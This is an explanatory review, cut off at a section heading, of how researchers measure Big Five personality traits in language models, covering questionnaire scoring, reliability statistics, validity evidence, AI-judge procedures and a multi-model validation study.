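# Measuring personality in language models with questionnaires and AI judges: validity, reliability and bias

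## What a personality score is and what would make it valid

Personality testing of language models means giving a model a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and turning its answers into scores for traits such as extraversion or agreeableness. Some researchers want to know what character a chatbot presents to its users. Others want to check that a model has adopted a persona they designed, or hope that a questionnaire can predict how a model will behave in other tasks. The model being tested, called the subject model, may answer by picking a number or by writing a sentence or two that a second model reads and rates. Most of the argument in this field is about whether the resulting scores measure the traits they are named after.

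### The Big Five and its questionnaire

The names usually come from the Big Five, the standard description of human personality by five traits. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace it back to the dictionary. Early personality psychologists collected the words that people use to describe one another (a 1936 list ran to almost 18,000), reasoning that any difference between people that matters socially will have found its way into the language. Later researchers had people rate themselves and others on shorter lists of such words and looked at which ratings rose and fell together. The same five clusters kept turning up:

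- Openness is the breadth, depth and originality of a person's mental life.
- Conscientiousness is impulse control in the service of tasks and goals, such as planning ahead and following rules.
- Extraversion is an energetic approach to the world, and covers sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion.
- Agreeableness is a trusting and altruistic attitude to others, as against an antagonistic one.
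- Neuroticism is a proneness to feel anxious, sad or tense.

These categories are called "Big" only because they are very broad. They describe how people differ from one another, and nothing in how they were developed guarantees that language models differ in the same ways.

A questionnaire measures the traits through items, which are single statements or questions. The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, or BFI-44, has 44 items that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", such as "is talkative", "worries a lot" and "does a thorough job". The respondent rates each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with 3 for neither. Eight items measure extraversion, eight neuroticism, nine agreeableness, nine conscientiousness and ten openness. A trait score is the mean rating of that trait's items, so it also runs from 1 to 5.

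Before taking the mean, the scorer reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, "Tends to be quiet" is an extraversion item, but a 5 on it suggests introversion. The scorer subtracts each of these answers from 6, so 5 becomes 1 and 2 becomes 4.

Reverse keying gives some protection against response bias, the tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one option, whatever the item says. Someone who circles 5 for every item without reading gets 3.5 for extraversion instead of 5, because three of the eight extraversion items are reversed. Openness is less protected, because only two of its ten items are reversed. The same person gets 4.2 for openness, which looks like a real result. John and colleagues therefore also describe a direct check. The BFI-44 contains 16 pairs of roughly opposite items, such as "is talkative" and "tends to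 be quiet", and the average of the raw answers to those 32 items shows how far a respondent leans towards agreeing with everything.

### Reliability, and what a high alpha leaves open

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives consistent results. Results can be inconsistent across items, occasions or raters, and researchers use separate statistics for each. Most of these statistics are correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive linear relation. John and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.85 between people's scores when they take the BFI-44 twice, three months apart.

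For consistency between items the usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced under that letter in 1951. Part of its appeal is convenience. As Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, point out, it needs only one sitting. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives the standardised form:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

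Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Eight items with an average correlation of 0.4 give 3.2 divided by 3.8, or about 0.84. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), a validation study of 18 models, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues count 0.70 as acceptable, 0.80 as good and 0.90 as excellent.

The r in the formula is a correlation across respondents, so alpha requires respondents who differ and can't be calculated from a single set of answers from one person or model. To calculate it for a model, researchers must create variation, for instance by changing the instructions or the persona around each item, or else pool many models. The result then describes only that collection of responses. Tavakol and Dennick stress that alpha is a property of the scores from a particular sample, so a good alpha among psychology students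 doesn't carry over to a set of chatbots.

Even a high alpha in the right sample does not show that the questionnaire measures the trait in its title. One reason is that alpha rises with the number of items. With 44 items, an average correlation of only 0.1 still gives an alpha of 0.83, practically the same as for the eight items above. Alpha also does not show whether the items measure one thing or several. Six items that all correlate at 0.3 give an alpha of 0.72. Six items in two groups of three, correlating at 0.6 within each group and 0.1 across groups, also give 0.72, although they measure two things. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, lists the belief that a high alpha implies a single construct (the unobservable thing a test is meant to measure) among the common misconceptions in that field.

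Answers to different items can also correlate because the items are worded almost identically. Alkhadim analyzed 37 students' answers to three items about wanting to do better than other students and found an alpha of 0.899. Removing the part of the correlations that overlapping wording could explain lowered alpha to 0.793. The size of that correction is debatable because it depends on treating a text-similarity score as a correlation, but the direction is hard to dispute. Tavakol and Dennick take an alpha above 0.90 as a hint that some items are redundant.

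The most important reason for language models is a bias that the items share. Suppose applicants for a sales job fill in an extraversion questionnaire, and some exaggerate more than others to look good. They agree that they are outgoing and deny that they are quiet more often than candid applicants do. The items then correlate well and alpha is high, but much of the score reflects willingness to exaggerate. The tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good is called social desirability. Reverse keying doesn't prevent it, because these applicants read each item and answer in the flattering direction.

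### Validity

Validity is how far a score reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity, according to Tavakol and Dennick, but a test can easily be reliable without being valid. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid.

Content validity means that the items cover the whole trait. An extraversion questionnaire with items only about parties, for example, would miss assertiveness and energy. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same trait, so people who rate themselves as outgoing should get similar ratings from their friends. Discriminant validity means that the score does not correlate strongly with measures of something else. In an example from Serapio-García and colleagues, a new depression test should correlate better with an established depression test than with a test of English. Criterion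 validity means that the score relates to outcomes the trait should affect outside the test. Conscientious students, for instance, tend to earn higher grades. Researchers often group convergent, discriminant and criterion validity together as construct validity.

For people, the BFI-44 passes these tests fairly well. John and colleagues reanalysed data in which people rated themselves and were each rated by three peers. Self-ratings and peer ratings of the same trait correlated at 0.55 on average, from 0.47 for conscientiousness to 0.67 for extraversion, while ratings of different traits correlated at 0.09 on average, ignoring sign. The peer ratings make this persuasive because peers don't share the respondent's answering habits. When the same respondent fills in two questionnaires on the same 1 to 5 scale, the results agree partly because of those habits, so for both models and people, agreement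 between two self-reports is weaker evidence than agreement between a self-report and an outside observer.

### How a model answers and how a judge scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

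Suppose the text is a BFI item with the instruction to reply with a number, and the model gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "5" 0.30, "3" 0.15, "2" 0.04 and "1" 0.01. Sampling from these probabilities would produce a 4 about half the time. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of a 4 in this example rises to 0.69. At 2, it drops to 0.36, and the unlikely answers become more likely.

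As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature 0. In the example, it returns a 4 every time, as it would if the model had given the 4 a probability of 0.99. Serapio-García and colleagues use a similar method, comparing only the allowed answer options and recording the most likely one.

Many studies instead let the subject model answer in its own words. A judge, which is a second and usually stronger language model, then reads the text and assigns a score. One example is the Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment, which *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes as a combination of open-ended Big Five prompts and AI raters. Because the judge is also a language model, its rating also comes from token probabilities and depends on the temperature. The judge can also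 have its own response biases, in addition to the subject model's.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time on a scale, such as 4 out of 5 for extraversion. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and chooses the one that shows more of the trait. Pointwise scores can be averaged directly, but they depend on the judge using the scale consistently. Pairwise judging avoids that problem but requires many more judgments (25 answers make 300 pairs). It also produces a ranking, so the answer ranked most extraverted may still show little extraversion.

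### Two readings of "personality"

Psychologists disagree about what a trait is. John and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Paul likes to go to parties because he is extraverted". The sentence is circular if "extraverted" only describes what Paul typically does, but it is an explanation if the word refers to something in his biology that produces the behaviour, as some trait theorists hold. Researchers who derived the Big Five from dictionary words have mostly stayed neutral.

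A model's score can be read in the same two ways. The trait claim is that the model has something like a person's trait, an inner disposition that shapes what it does. The pattern claim is only that the model's output follows a stable pattern that can be labelled "agreeable" or "conscientious". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models' answers are stable enough to score and differ systematically between models, which gives the pattern claim some support. Its review of that work also finds that nobody has established that a model's score means what an equal score would mean for a person.

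In *LLMs Aren’t Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assess the claim that language models have personality traits against six characteristics that psychologists commonly attribute to traits. A trait is an internal factor, present in the person and not just in their answers. It is relatively stable over time and consistent across situations. It marks differences between individuals, influences and predicts behaviour, and aptly summarises how somebody behaves. They conclude that language models fully meet none of the six, in a short position paper that reviews other groups' experiments and reports no new ones.

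The evidence on internal factors is mixed, with some studies finding consistent answers across items and others finding answers that change with the format of the test. The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. Personas that researchers assign by prompt carry over into essays and social media posts, but models' self-reports do not consistently predict behaviour such as honesty or sycophancy. There is little evidence on stability over time, since the studies that found similar scores on repeated testing did not report test-retest coefficients, and another study found limited stability. The case against consistency across situations is stronger, because scores change with the wording of the prompt, the assigned persona and even the conversational partner. On individual differences, most of the studies in the review find the same flattering profile across models, high on openness, conscientiousness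 and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Some questionnaire items also describe models poorly, such as "I leave my belongings around", because models have no belongings.

"Fully" is a demanding standard, and people would not meet it perfectly either. John and colleagues describe human traits as relatively stable, not "set in plaster". Some of the evidence is also weaker than it seems. A model that plays an introvert on request has followed an instruction, which is little evidence of how it answers by default. Sensitivity to trivial rewording is stronger evidence against the trait claim, because a change unrelated to the trait moves the score. The review probably shows that the trait claim is unproven, but not that it is false.

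Even the pattern claim needs evidence. Zierahn and colleagues ask for test-retest reliability, consistency across situations and measurement invariance for any measure of stable characteristics in models. Measurement invariance means that the same score stands for the same thing in everyone being compared. If people in one country avoid the ends of a scale out of politeness, a 4 from them does not mean the same as a 4 from people in a neighbouring country. The same could be true of models from two companies.

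The pattern also has to reflect the trait it is named after. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that responses can be systematic without any trait behind them, because the respondent may be reacting to the form of the answer rather than the content of the item. A model that tends towards the upper end of every scale has a stable pattern, but calling that pattern agreeableness would be misleading. The name fits only if the pattern follows what the items mean and reappears when researchers change the items, the framing or the task. Anyone who calls a chatbot agreeable based on a questionnaire is also predicting how it will behave in conversation, and needs some evidence from conversations to support the prediction.

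## From 44 statements to five scores: a judge-scored questionnaire step by step

Having a model answer a questionnaire in its own words seems closer to observing a conversation than having it pick numbers. How much closer depends on what the model has to write and what the judge has to rate. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts for both the model and the judge, so readers can follow the measurement from the first sentence to the final score.

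They wanted to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. Their method, steering, adds a list of numbers (a vector) to the model's internal activations while it generates text. Each trait has its own vector, which the researchers derive from texts labelled high or low on that trait and multiply by a strength that sets how far the model moves. To see whether the model had changed, they gave it the BFI-44 with and without steering, in three steps:

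1. The subject model writes a first-person sentence of under 15 words in response to each of the 44 statements, at temperature 1.0.
2. The judge, GPT-4 at temperature 0, reads all 44 sentences in one call and returns 44 whole numbers from 1 to 5.
3. The scorer flips the reverse-keyed items and averages the ratings by trait, as for a human respondent.

The first step differs from an ordinary questionnaire mainly in that the model answers in its own words. The prompt tells the model that it is taking a personality test and should be honest about its "current internal state". It encourages nuanced answers such as "It depends on the situation" and forbids a bare "agree" or "disagree". Without steering, the model answered "is talkative" with "I'm generally talkative, but not excessively so."

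Hoppe and colleagues report an output limit of 20 tokens, which does not fit this description. Twenty tokens is about enough for one 15-word sentence, but the published prompt asks for 44 such sentences in a single list, which would take several hundred tokens. The model may have answered one statement at a time with a different prompt, or the limit may have applied to another part of the experiments. The paper does not explain this, and the difference matters for the scores. A model that writes one long list has its earlier answers in its context and can stay consistent with them, so items may agree for reasons unrelated to the trait. A tight limit could also cut off a sentence before its qualification, which would turn the answer above into a plain "I'm generally talkative".

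Using a single judge call has a similar weakness. GPT-4 receives the whole self-portrait at once, so a dozen exuberant sentences may affect how it interprets an ambiguous one. Also, if the subject model skips a statement, every later sentence moves up one place and the judge may compare it with the wrong item.

Hoppe and colleagues refer to the standard formula for calculating scores. The key in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, a collection of questionnaires, lists the extraversion items as 1, 6R, 11, 16, 21R, 26, 31R and 36, where R marks a reverse-keyed item. Even a standard key needs checking. The PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* for the BFI-44 leaves item 42, "likes to cooperate with others", out of the agreeableness average, so two researchers using different published keys can get different agreeableness scores from the same ratings.

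### A worked extraversion score

The table below applies the extraversion key to eight invented sentences. The columns headed "Agreement" and "Points" show the correct procedure. The last two columns show an error explained below the table.

| BFI-44 item | Invented sentence | Agreement | Points | Trait rating | Points after a wrong flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is talkative | I enjoy a chat with almost anyone. | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
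| 6. Is reserved (reversed) | I'm reserved at first, then I open up. | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11. Is full of energy | I usually have energy to spare. | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16. Generates a lot of enthusiasm | I love getting people excited about an idea! | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 21. Tends to be quiet (reversed) | I'm seldom the quiet one in a group. | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 26. Has an assertive personality | I speak up on some things and let others go. | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
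| 31. Is sometimes shy, inhibited (reversed) | I never feel shy around people. | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 36. Is outgoing, sociable | I like meeting new people most of the time. | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Mean** | | | **4.00** | | **3.25** |

The answer "I never feel shy around people" expresses strong disagreement with item 31, so the judge gives it a 1 for agreement and the scorer turns the 1 into a 5. The eight item scores add up to 32, and dividing by 8 gives an extraversion score of 4.00.

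Now suppose the judge rates how extraverted each sentence sounds. The same sentence then gets a 5, because a person who never feels shy is very extraverted. If the scorer still flips it, the 5 becomes a 1. The total drops to 26 and the score to 3.25, even though the sentences and the judge's interpretation of them haven't changed.

Hoppe and colleagues are ambiguous about what the judge rates. In their main text, they describe the rating as the degree of agreement "with the target trait", but in the judge's prompt, they ask how strongly the subject agrees with the original BFI statement. The two ratings coincide for "is talkative" but are opposites for "tends to be quiet". Either can produce a correct score, provided that agreement ratings for statements like the second are flipped and trait ratings are not.

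The damage is easy to calculate for a respondent whose sentences all show the same level of extraversion, x. The five ordinary items contribute x each and the three reversed items contribute 6 − x each:

score = (5x + 3(6 − x)) / 8 = 2.25 + 0.25x

A complete introvert (x = 1) gets 2.5 and a complete extravert (x = 5) gets 3.5, so the error shrinks the range of scores from four points to one, around the middle of the scale. The range is even narrower for agreeableness, where four of the nine items are reversed and consistent respondents can only score between 2.78 and 3.22.

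This gives a rough test of what happened. The reported agreeableness scores, 4.00 before steering and 2.62 after, both fall outside that narrow band, and so does the steered extraversion score of 4.20 outside its own. Consistent answers combined with the error on every item could not produce these figures. GPT-4 probably followed the prompt, and the description in the main text is probably just loose. (The sample item there, "I am the life of the party", isn't in the BFI-44 either.)

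Occasional confusion is harder to rule out. All the rubric's detailed examples concern talkativeness, and one example of strong disagreement is "I am very quiet". As a response to "tends to be quiet", that sentence is strong agreement and should get a 5. A judge that matched the sentence to the example would give it a 1, which the scorer would flip to a 5. The quiet respondent would gain four points on the item and half a point on extraversion.

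### What the steered model scored

With steering, extraversion rose from 3.50 to 4.20, neuroticism rose from 2.88 to 4.1, and agreeableness fell from 4.00 to 2.62, all in the intended direction.

The text also became less predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The text's perplexity rose 46%, from 9.95 to 14.54, while F1, Hoppe and colleagues' measure of generation quality, fell 23%. They had set limits of 50% for the rise and 25% for the fall, so the steering was close to the strongest they would accept.

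When the researchers steered at randomly chosen layers, perplexity rose just as much, to 14.79, but the scores stayed near their starting points, at 3.30 for extraversion, 2.92 for neuroticism and 3.83 for agreeableness. This supports the measurement, because it shows that the judge was not simply giving more extreme ratings to disturbed text.

The precision of the scores is less clear. The steered extraversion score of 4.20 is probably a mean over several runs, because eight whole-number ratings can average 4.125 or 4.25 but not 4.20. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or any error bars. The subject model answered at temperature 1.0, so part of any difference is chance. The shifts in neuroticism (1.22 points) and agreeableness (1.38) look too large to be mainly chance. The 0.70 shift in extraversion is harder to judge, because it amounts to fewer than six rating points across eight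 items.

### Does the judge measure behaviour?

Hoppe and colleagues say their procedure objectively measures the model's "actual behavioral tendencies", independent of its self-perception. They argue that self-reported scores are often unreliable and that a separate judge provides an external view.

The external judge reads only the subject model's descriptions of itself, each written in response to a statement that begins "I see myself as someone who...". When a steered model calls itself "a total go-getter", for example, GPT-4 can score that claim about energy but has no way to check it. If the subject model describes itself too favourably, the scores will reflect that bias even when the judge rates the answers accurately.

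Separating the two roles does solve a smaller problem. The subject model no longer chooses a digit, so any preference it has for a particular digit cannot directly affect the score. The judge's own biases can, however, and a later section examines them.

The sentences also show some real behaviour, namely how the model writes. Hoppe and colleagues print five pairs of answers with and without steering. All five steered sentences end in an exclamation mark, and none of the unsteered ones does. Three of the steered sentences describe the speaker as a "total" something, and some words are in capitals. Anyone can observe this change in style without trusting the model's description of itself. But the judge's prompt covers only agreement, and the final score doesn't show how much of it came from style or content.

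Another limit is that the judge has to return a number from 1 to 5 even when a sentence is off-topic, because the prompt offers no way to mark it as such. In one of the five pairs, the steered model responded to "has few artistic interests" by calling itself "a total diva" who always has to be the star of the show, which is about attention-seeking and has almost nothing to do with art. The score still counts towards openness, a trait the researchers were trying to keep neutral.

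### Tuning to the judge that also grades

Hoppe and colleagues also used GPT-4's score as the main target when they searched for the best steering strengths, subject to the limits on perplexity and F1. They then reported the same score as the evidence that steering worked, so the reported scores partly result from a search for high scores.

Chance alone would inflate the score somewhat. If steering had no effect and the scores at ten different strengths varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15, the highest score would still be about 0.23 points above the average. That is far too little to explain a change of more than a point, and repeating the measurement at the chosen strength would remove this inflation.

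A systematic bias in the judge is a more serious problem, because repetition does not remove it. If GPT-4 scores exclamation marks and capital letters as strong agreement, the search will favour strengths that produce them, and the same judge will then give the trait a higher score. The published sentences are compatible with this, but they are also what we would expect from a model that had become more extraverted and more neurotic. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a judge, and preferably a questionnaire, that was not used in the tuning.

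### LMLPA and the case for text over numbers

An earlier procedure, the Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment, also combines open questions with an AI rater. *LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for not asking for numbers.

One problem is that a questionnaire written for people fits language models badly. Items such as "can be moody" presuppose emotions, which the researchers believe models cannot have. They therefore rewrote all 44 items as open questions about language use and revised them with help from five psychologists and counsellors. "Is talkative" became "To what extent do you produce lengthy responses?" and "is depressed, blue" became a question about generating text that expresses sadness, hopelessness or low energy.

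The other reason is that the layout of the scale affects the numbers a model picks. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the original BFI twice, once with 5 meaning "very much like me" and once with 1 meaning that. After they converted the answers to the same direction, 16 of the 44 differed. They summarise the agreement with Cohen's weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.401 for the BFI and 0.877 for their own system, which had only six differences.

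This comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage. In the BFI test, the model describing itself saw the reversed scale, whereas in the second test the rater saw it, and the rater has the easier task of reading a finished sentence. In a separate test that gives a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of the answer words in the subject model's prompt and got a kappa of 0.730. That still looks like an improvement over 0.401, but with only 44 items the 95% confidence intervals (0.554 to 0.905 and 0.175 to 0.626) overlap slightly.

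Every answer had to contain "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", so the text was closer to a number than it might seem. Each answer also had to include an explanation, which proved useful at least once. When asked how far it generates disrespectful text, GPT-4-Turbo replied in one run that it never does and in the other that it always strives to be respectful. A program that looked only for the frequency word would have recorded opposite answers.

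For most sentences, though, the frequency word gives the rater a strong hint. This probably helps explain why GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the 44 answers correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those of three human raters. The correlations show that a judge can rate such sentences much as people do, but not whether the sentences are true. Some of the claims would be easy to check. For example, counting the words in a model's responses would show whether they are lengthy.

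Zheng and colleagues also resolved the ambiguity about reverse-keyed items in the opposite way. Their rater scores the trait itself, for example from "very introverted" to "very extroverted", and they average the scores without flipping any. The arithmetic is correct, but the rater has to work out the direction of each question. Their reliability analysis offers some evidence that this did not always work. Cronbach's alpha was high for every trait, from 0.869 to 0.936, and there were only five items whose removal would have raised it. All five are reverse-keyed in the BFI, although only 16 of the 44 items are. The rater may have confused the directions, or the new wording may have drifted from the trait. One of the five asks how far the model looks for logical flaws in arguments, which chatbots are expected to do, so it is a doubtful sign of disagreeableness.

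There is another reason to be cautious about the high alphas. To get varied respondents, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo 250 different instructions, many of which told it outright to be "very warm, very kind" or the reverse. Such instructions make items about the same trait rise and fall together. Even so, the ratings did not separate into five traits, although five averages can still be calculated from them. Zheng and colleagues kept four components from a principal component analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together. The conscientiousness items were spread mainly between a component dominated by openness and one dominated by neuroticism.

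### Written anchors, repeated calls and separate judges

Two other studies from 2026 tighten different parts of the procedure. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes both the question and the rating. It studies user simulators, which are models instructed to act as a particular person. Its 18 open-ended prompts ask the simulated person to describe specific behaviour instead of rating itself.

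The judge then scores one answer at a time, using a separate description for each score. For one assertiveness item, a 1 describes someone who almost never states a view and follows others throughout, a 3 describes someone who states a view but then leaves the matter to others, and a 5 describes someone who holds firm and persuades others when they disagree. The prompt specifies which direction counts as high, which removes the ambiguity that affects reverse-keyed items. It also instructs the judge to ignore length and vivid writing, to support the score with three to five verbatim quotations, and to look for evidence against a high score before giving one. Zhang and colleagues average the scores from three independent calls.

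Averaging reduces only the variation between calls. A judge that scores eloquent answers too highly will do so in all three calls, so comparing different judges is more informative. The researchers had two other models score many of the same answers, and the resulting correlations differed by only 0.019 on average. The findings therefore do not depend on one judge, although all three could still share a bias.

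Zhang and colleagues also included a check without a judge, in which the simulated person chooses between courses of action in 30 everyday situations and each option has a preset score. For 75 well-known characters and public figures, these choices correlated at 0.80 with the simulator's numerical self-report, compared with 0.71 for the judged answers. The gap was wider on a concordance coefficient, which also accounts for differences in level, at 0.75 for the choices and 0.59 for the judged answers. A judge that rated everyone half a point too low would leave the correlation unchanged but reduce concordance, so judged scores seem better suited to ranking personas than to measuring their exact position on the scale.

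Even the improved questions do not quite measure behaviour. When a simulator recounts how it stood its ground in a meeting, it is making up a story that fits the persona, and its scenario choices are hypothetical too.

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, come closer by having models talk to each other. Their system is meant to give a model any Big Five profile, with each trait set between 0 and 100. To test it, they assign random profiles to two agents and have them talk for ten turns on a topic chosen to bring out one trait, such as a disagreement with a friend for agreeableness. A judge then picks the agent that shows more of that trait. In this pairwise judging, guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

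They also kept training and evaluation separate. Llama-3.1-70B scored the candidate answers used in training, while GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the final dialogues. They trained on two questionnaires, the BFI and a 120-item inventory, and tested on two others. In addition, 59 people rated a sample of 50 dialogues. On Llama-3-8B, which Hoppe and colleagues also steered, the AI judges picked the right agent 75.3% of the time and the human raters 78.7%.

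The questionnaire results look even better but deserve less weight. Cho and colleagues measure the typical distance between the intended profile and the one recovered from the model's answers. For Llama-3-8B it was 10.5 points, compared with about 28.9 for always answering with the midpoint. However, part of the training taught the model to give questionnaire answers that fit a target profile, and one of the two test questionnaires, the BFI-2, is a revision of the BFI. Some of the success must therefore come from skill at filling in questionnaires. Not all of it can, because without this part of the training the judges' accuracy on the dialogues fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, which is close to chance.

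Cho and colleagues also tested a steering method for comparison, and its results show that success can depend heavily on the measure. On Llama-3-8B, the judges identified the right agent in 77.3% of cases, slightly more often than with the new system. Yet they gave the dialogues only 2.6 out of 100 for naturalness, and human raters gave them 20.2. The profiles recovered from the questionnaires were 28.8 points off target, no better than always answering with the midpoint. Hoppe and colleagues used a different steering method, so this does not overturn their scores. But it produced a trait that readers could recognise in conversation and that mostly did not show up in the model's own questionnaire answers.

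## The case for questionnaires: a validation study of 18 models

The best evidence that a model's questionnaire answers can agree with its other writing comes from a validation study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which is also the strongest case for questionnaire scores in general. They first reported results for five of Google's PaLM models in 2023, and later added models from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI to reach 18. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in December 2025, according to *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), a news item from Gates Cambridge, a scholarship programme that supports one of the lead researchers. The newest model in the study is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

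### Fifty biographies in place of respondents

Alpha and similar coefficients require differences between respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues created these differences by putting a short biography before each item and telling the model to answer in a way that matched the biography. One biography describes a person who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter.

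The 50 biographies came from PersonaChat, a public collection of fictional profiles. The researchers combined each one with five lead-ins (such as "Thinking about the statement") and five wordings of the rating instruction. Each of the resulting 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) stands in for one respondent.

Every simulated respondent answered 419 items: 44 from the BFI, 300 from the IPIP-NEO (a longer Big Five questionnaire with 60 items per trait), and 75 from tests of emotion, aggression, values and creativity. Since each respondent stayed the same across all the tests, the researchers could compare its extraversion scores on the two Big Five questionnaires, just as they would for a person who had filled in both.

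The model saw only one item at a time, so it could not make its answers consistent with earlier ones, as models may have done in Hoppe and colleagues' procedure. The researchers always recorded the most likely of the allowed answers, so all the variation between respondents came from the prompts. Outside the PaLM family, where access to a model's probabilities varied, they used software that allowed only valid answers.

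### Three reliability coefficients

Serapio-García and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega for each trait. Lambda 6 measures how well the answers to all the other items predict the answers to each one. Omega uses factor analysis, which looks for common influences behind correlated answers, to estimate how far the items reflect a single influence. All three coefficients had to reach 0.70 for a trait's scores to count as acceptably reliable. The researchers called values in the 0.60s questionable, those in the 0.50s poor and anything lower unacceptable.

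The results depended mainly on training. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions. None of the six base models gave reliable answers. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, reliability generally rose with size, and alpha for GPT-4o was between 0.95 and 0.97 on the five IPIP-NEO traits.

These alphas are less impressive than they look, because each trait has 60 items. By the formula given earlier, an average correlation of only 0.13 between items is enough for an alpha of 0.90, and GPT-4o's 0.97 corresponds to an average of about 0.35.

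The results for PaLM 62B, a base model, show why one coefficient is not enough. Its omega was close to 1 for every trait, yet its alpha for conscientiousness was −0.55. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that nearly every respondent gave the same extreme answer to some items, or that the model misunderstood what some items were about. A response bias could also explain it. If a change of prompt moved the answers to all items up or down together, regardless of content, the reverse-keyed items would move in the opposite direction from the rest once they were flipped for scoring, and the correlations would largely cancel out in alpha. A factor analysis would still find one strong common influence, but it would be the response bias rather than conscientiousness.

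### Agreement between the two questionnaires

For convergent validity, the IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait had to correlate at 0.60 or more on average. For discriminant validity, this correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The table shows seven of the models, with alpha for the IPIP-NEO.

| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits | Average gap |
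|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

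Size alone did not make a model's scores on the two questionnaires correlate. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times as large as Flan-PaLM 8B, but without instruction tuning its scores on the two were unrelated.

GPT-3.5 Turbo fails in a more instructive way. Its alphas are good or excellent, and scores for the same trait, such as its two extraversion scores, should agree well. But scores for different traits also correlate at 0.55, so a respondent who scores high on one trait tends to score high or low on the others. This would happen if the model mostly distinguished pleasant characters from unpleasant ones.

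Seven of the 18 models meet both standards in the detailed results. The exact number is uncertain because the study's summary table gives lower gaps for two of the seven, Llama 2-Chat 70B (0.39 instead of 0.42) and GPT-4o mini (0.38 instead of 0.43), which puts both just below the cut-off.

### Emotion, aggression, values and creativity

To test criterion validity, the researchers used 11 further scales to measure characteristics linked to personality in people. Based on those links, they expected extraversion to go with positive emotion, neuroticism with negative emotion, agreeableness with low aggression, openness with creativity, and conscientiousness with valuing achievement, conformity and security.

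Neuroticism had the expected relation to emotion in all the instruction-tuned models. Extraversion did too, except in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. The correlations between openness and creativity ranged from 0.59 to 0.84 in the better models but were negative in PaLM 62B.

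The pattern was less clear for agreeableness. Among the PaLM models, its relation to aggression depended more on size than on instruction tuning. Even the base PaLM 62B passed this test, although the reliability of its agreeableness scores was questionable (alpha was 0.67).

All 11 scales rely on self-description and don't measure behaviour. The same model, with the same biography in its prompt, answered the questions about both agreeableness and aggression. A model that has learned how people describe themselves could produce the expected correlations from that alone. Serapio-García and colleagues recognise this problem, which is one reason they also examined text that the models wrote.

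### Setting a trait and reading the text

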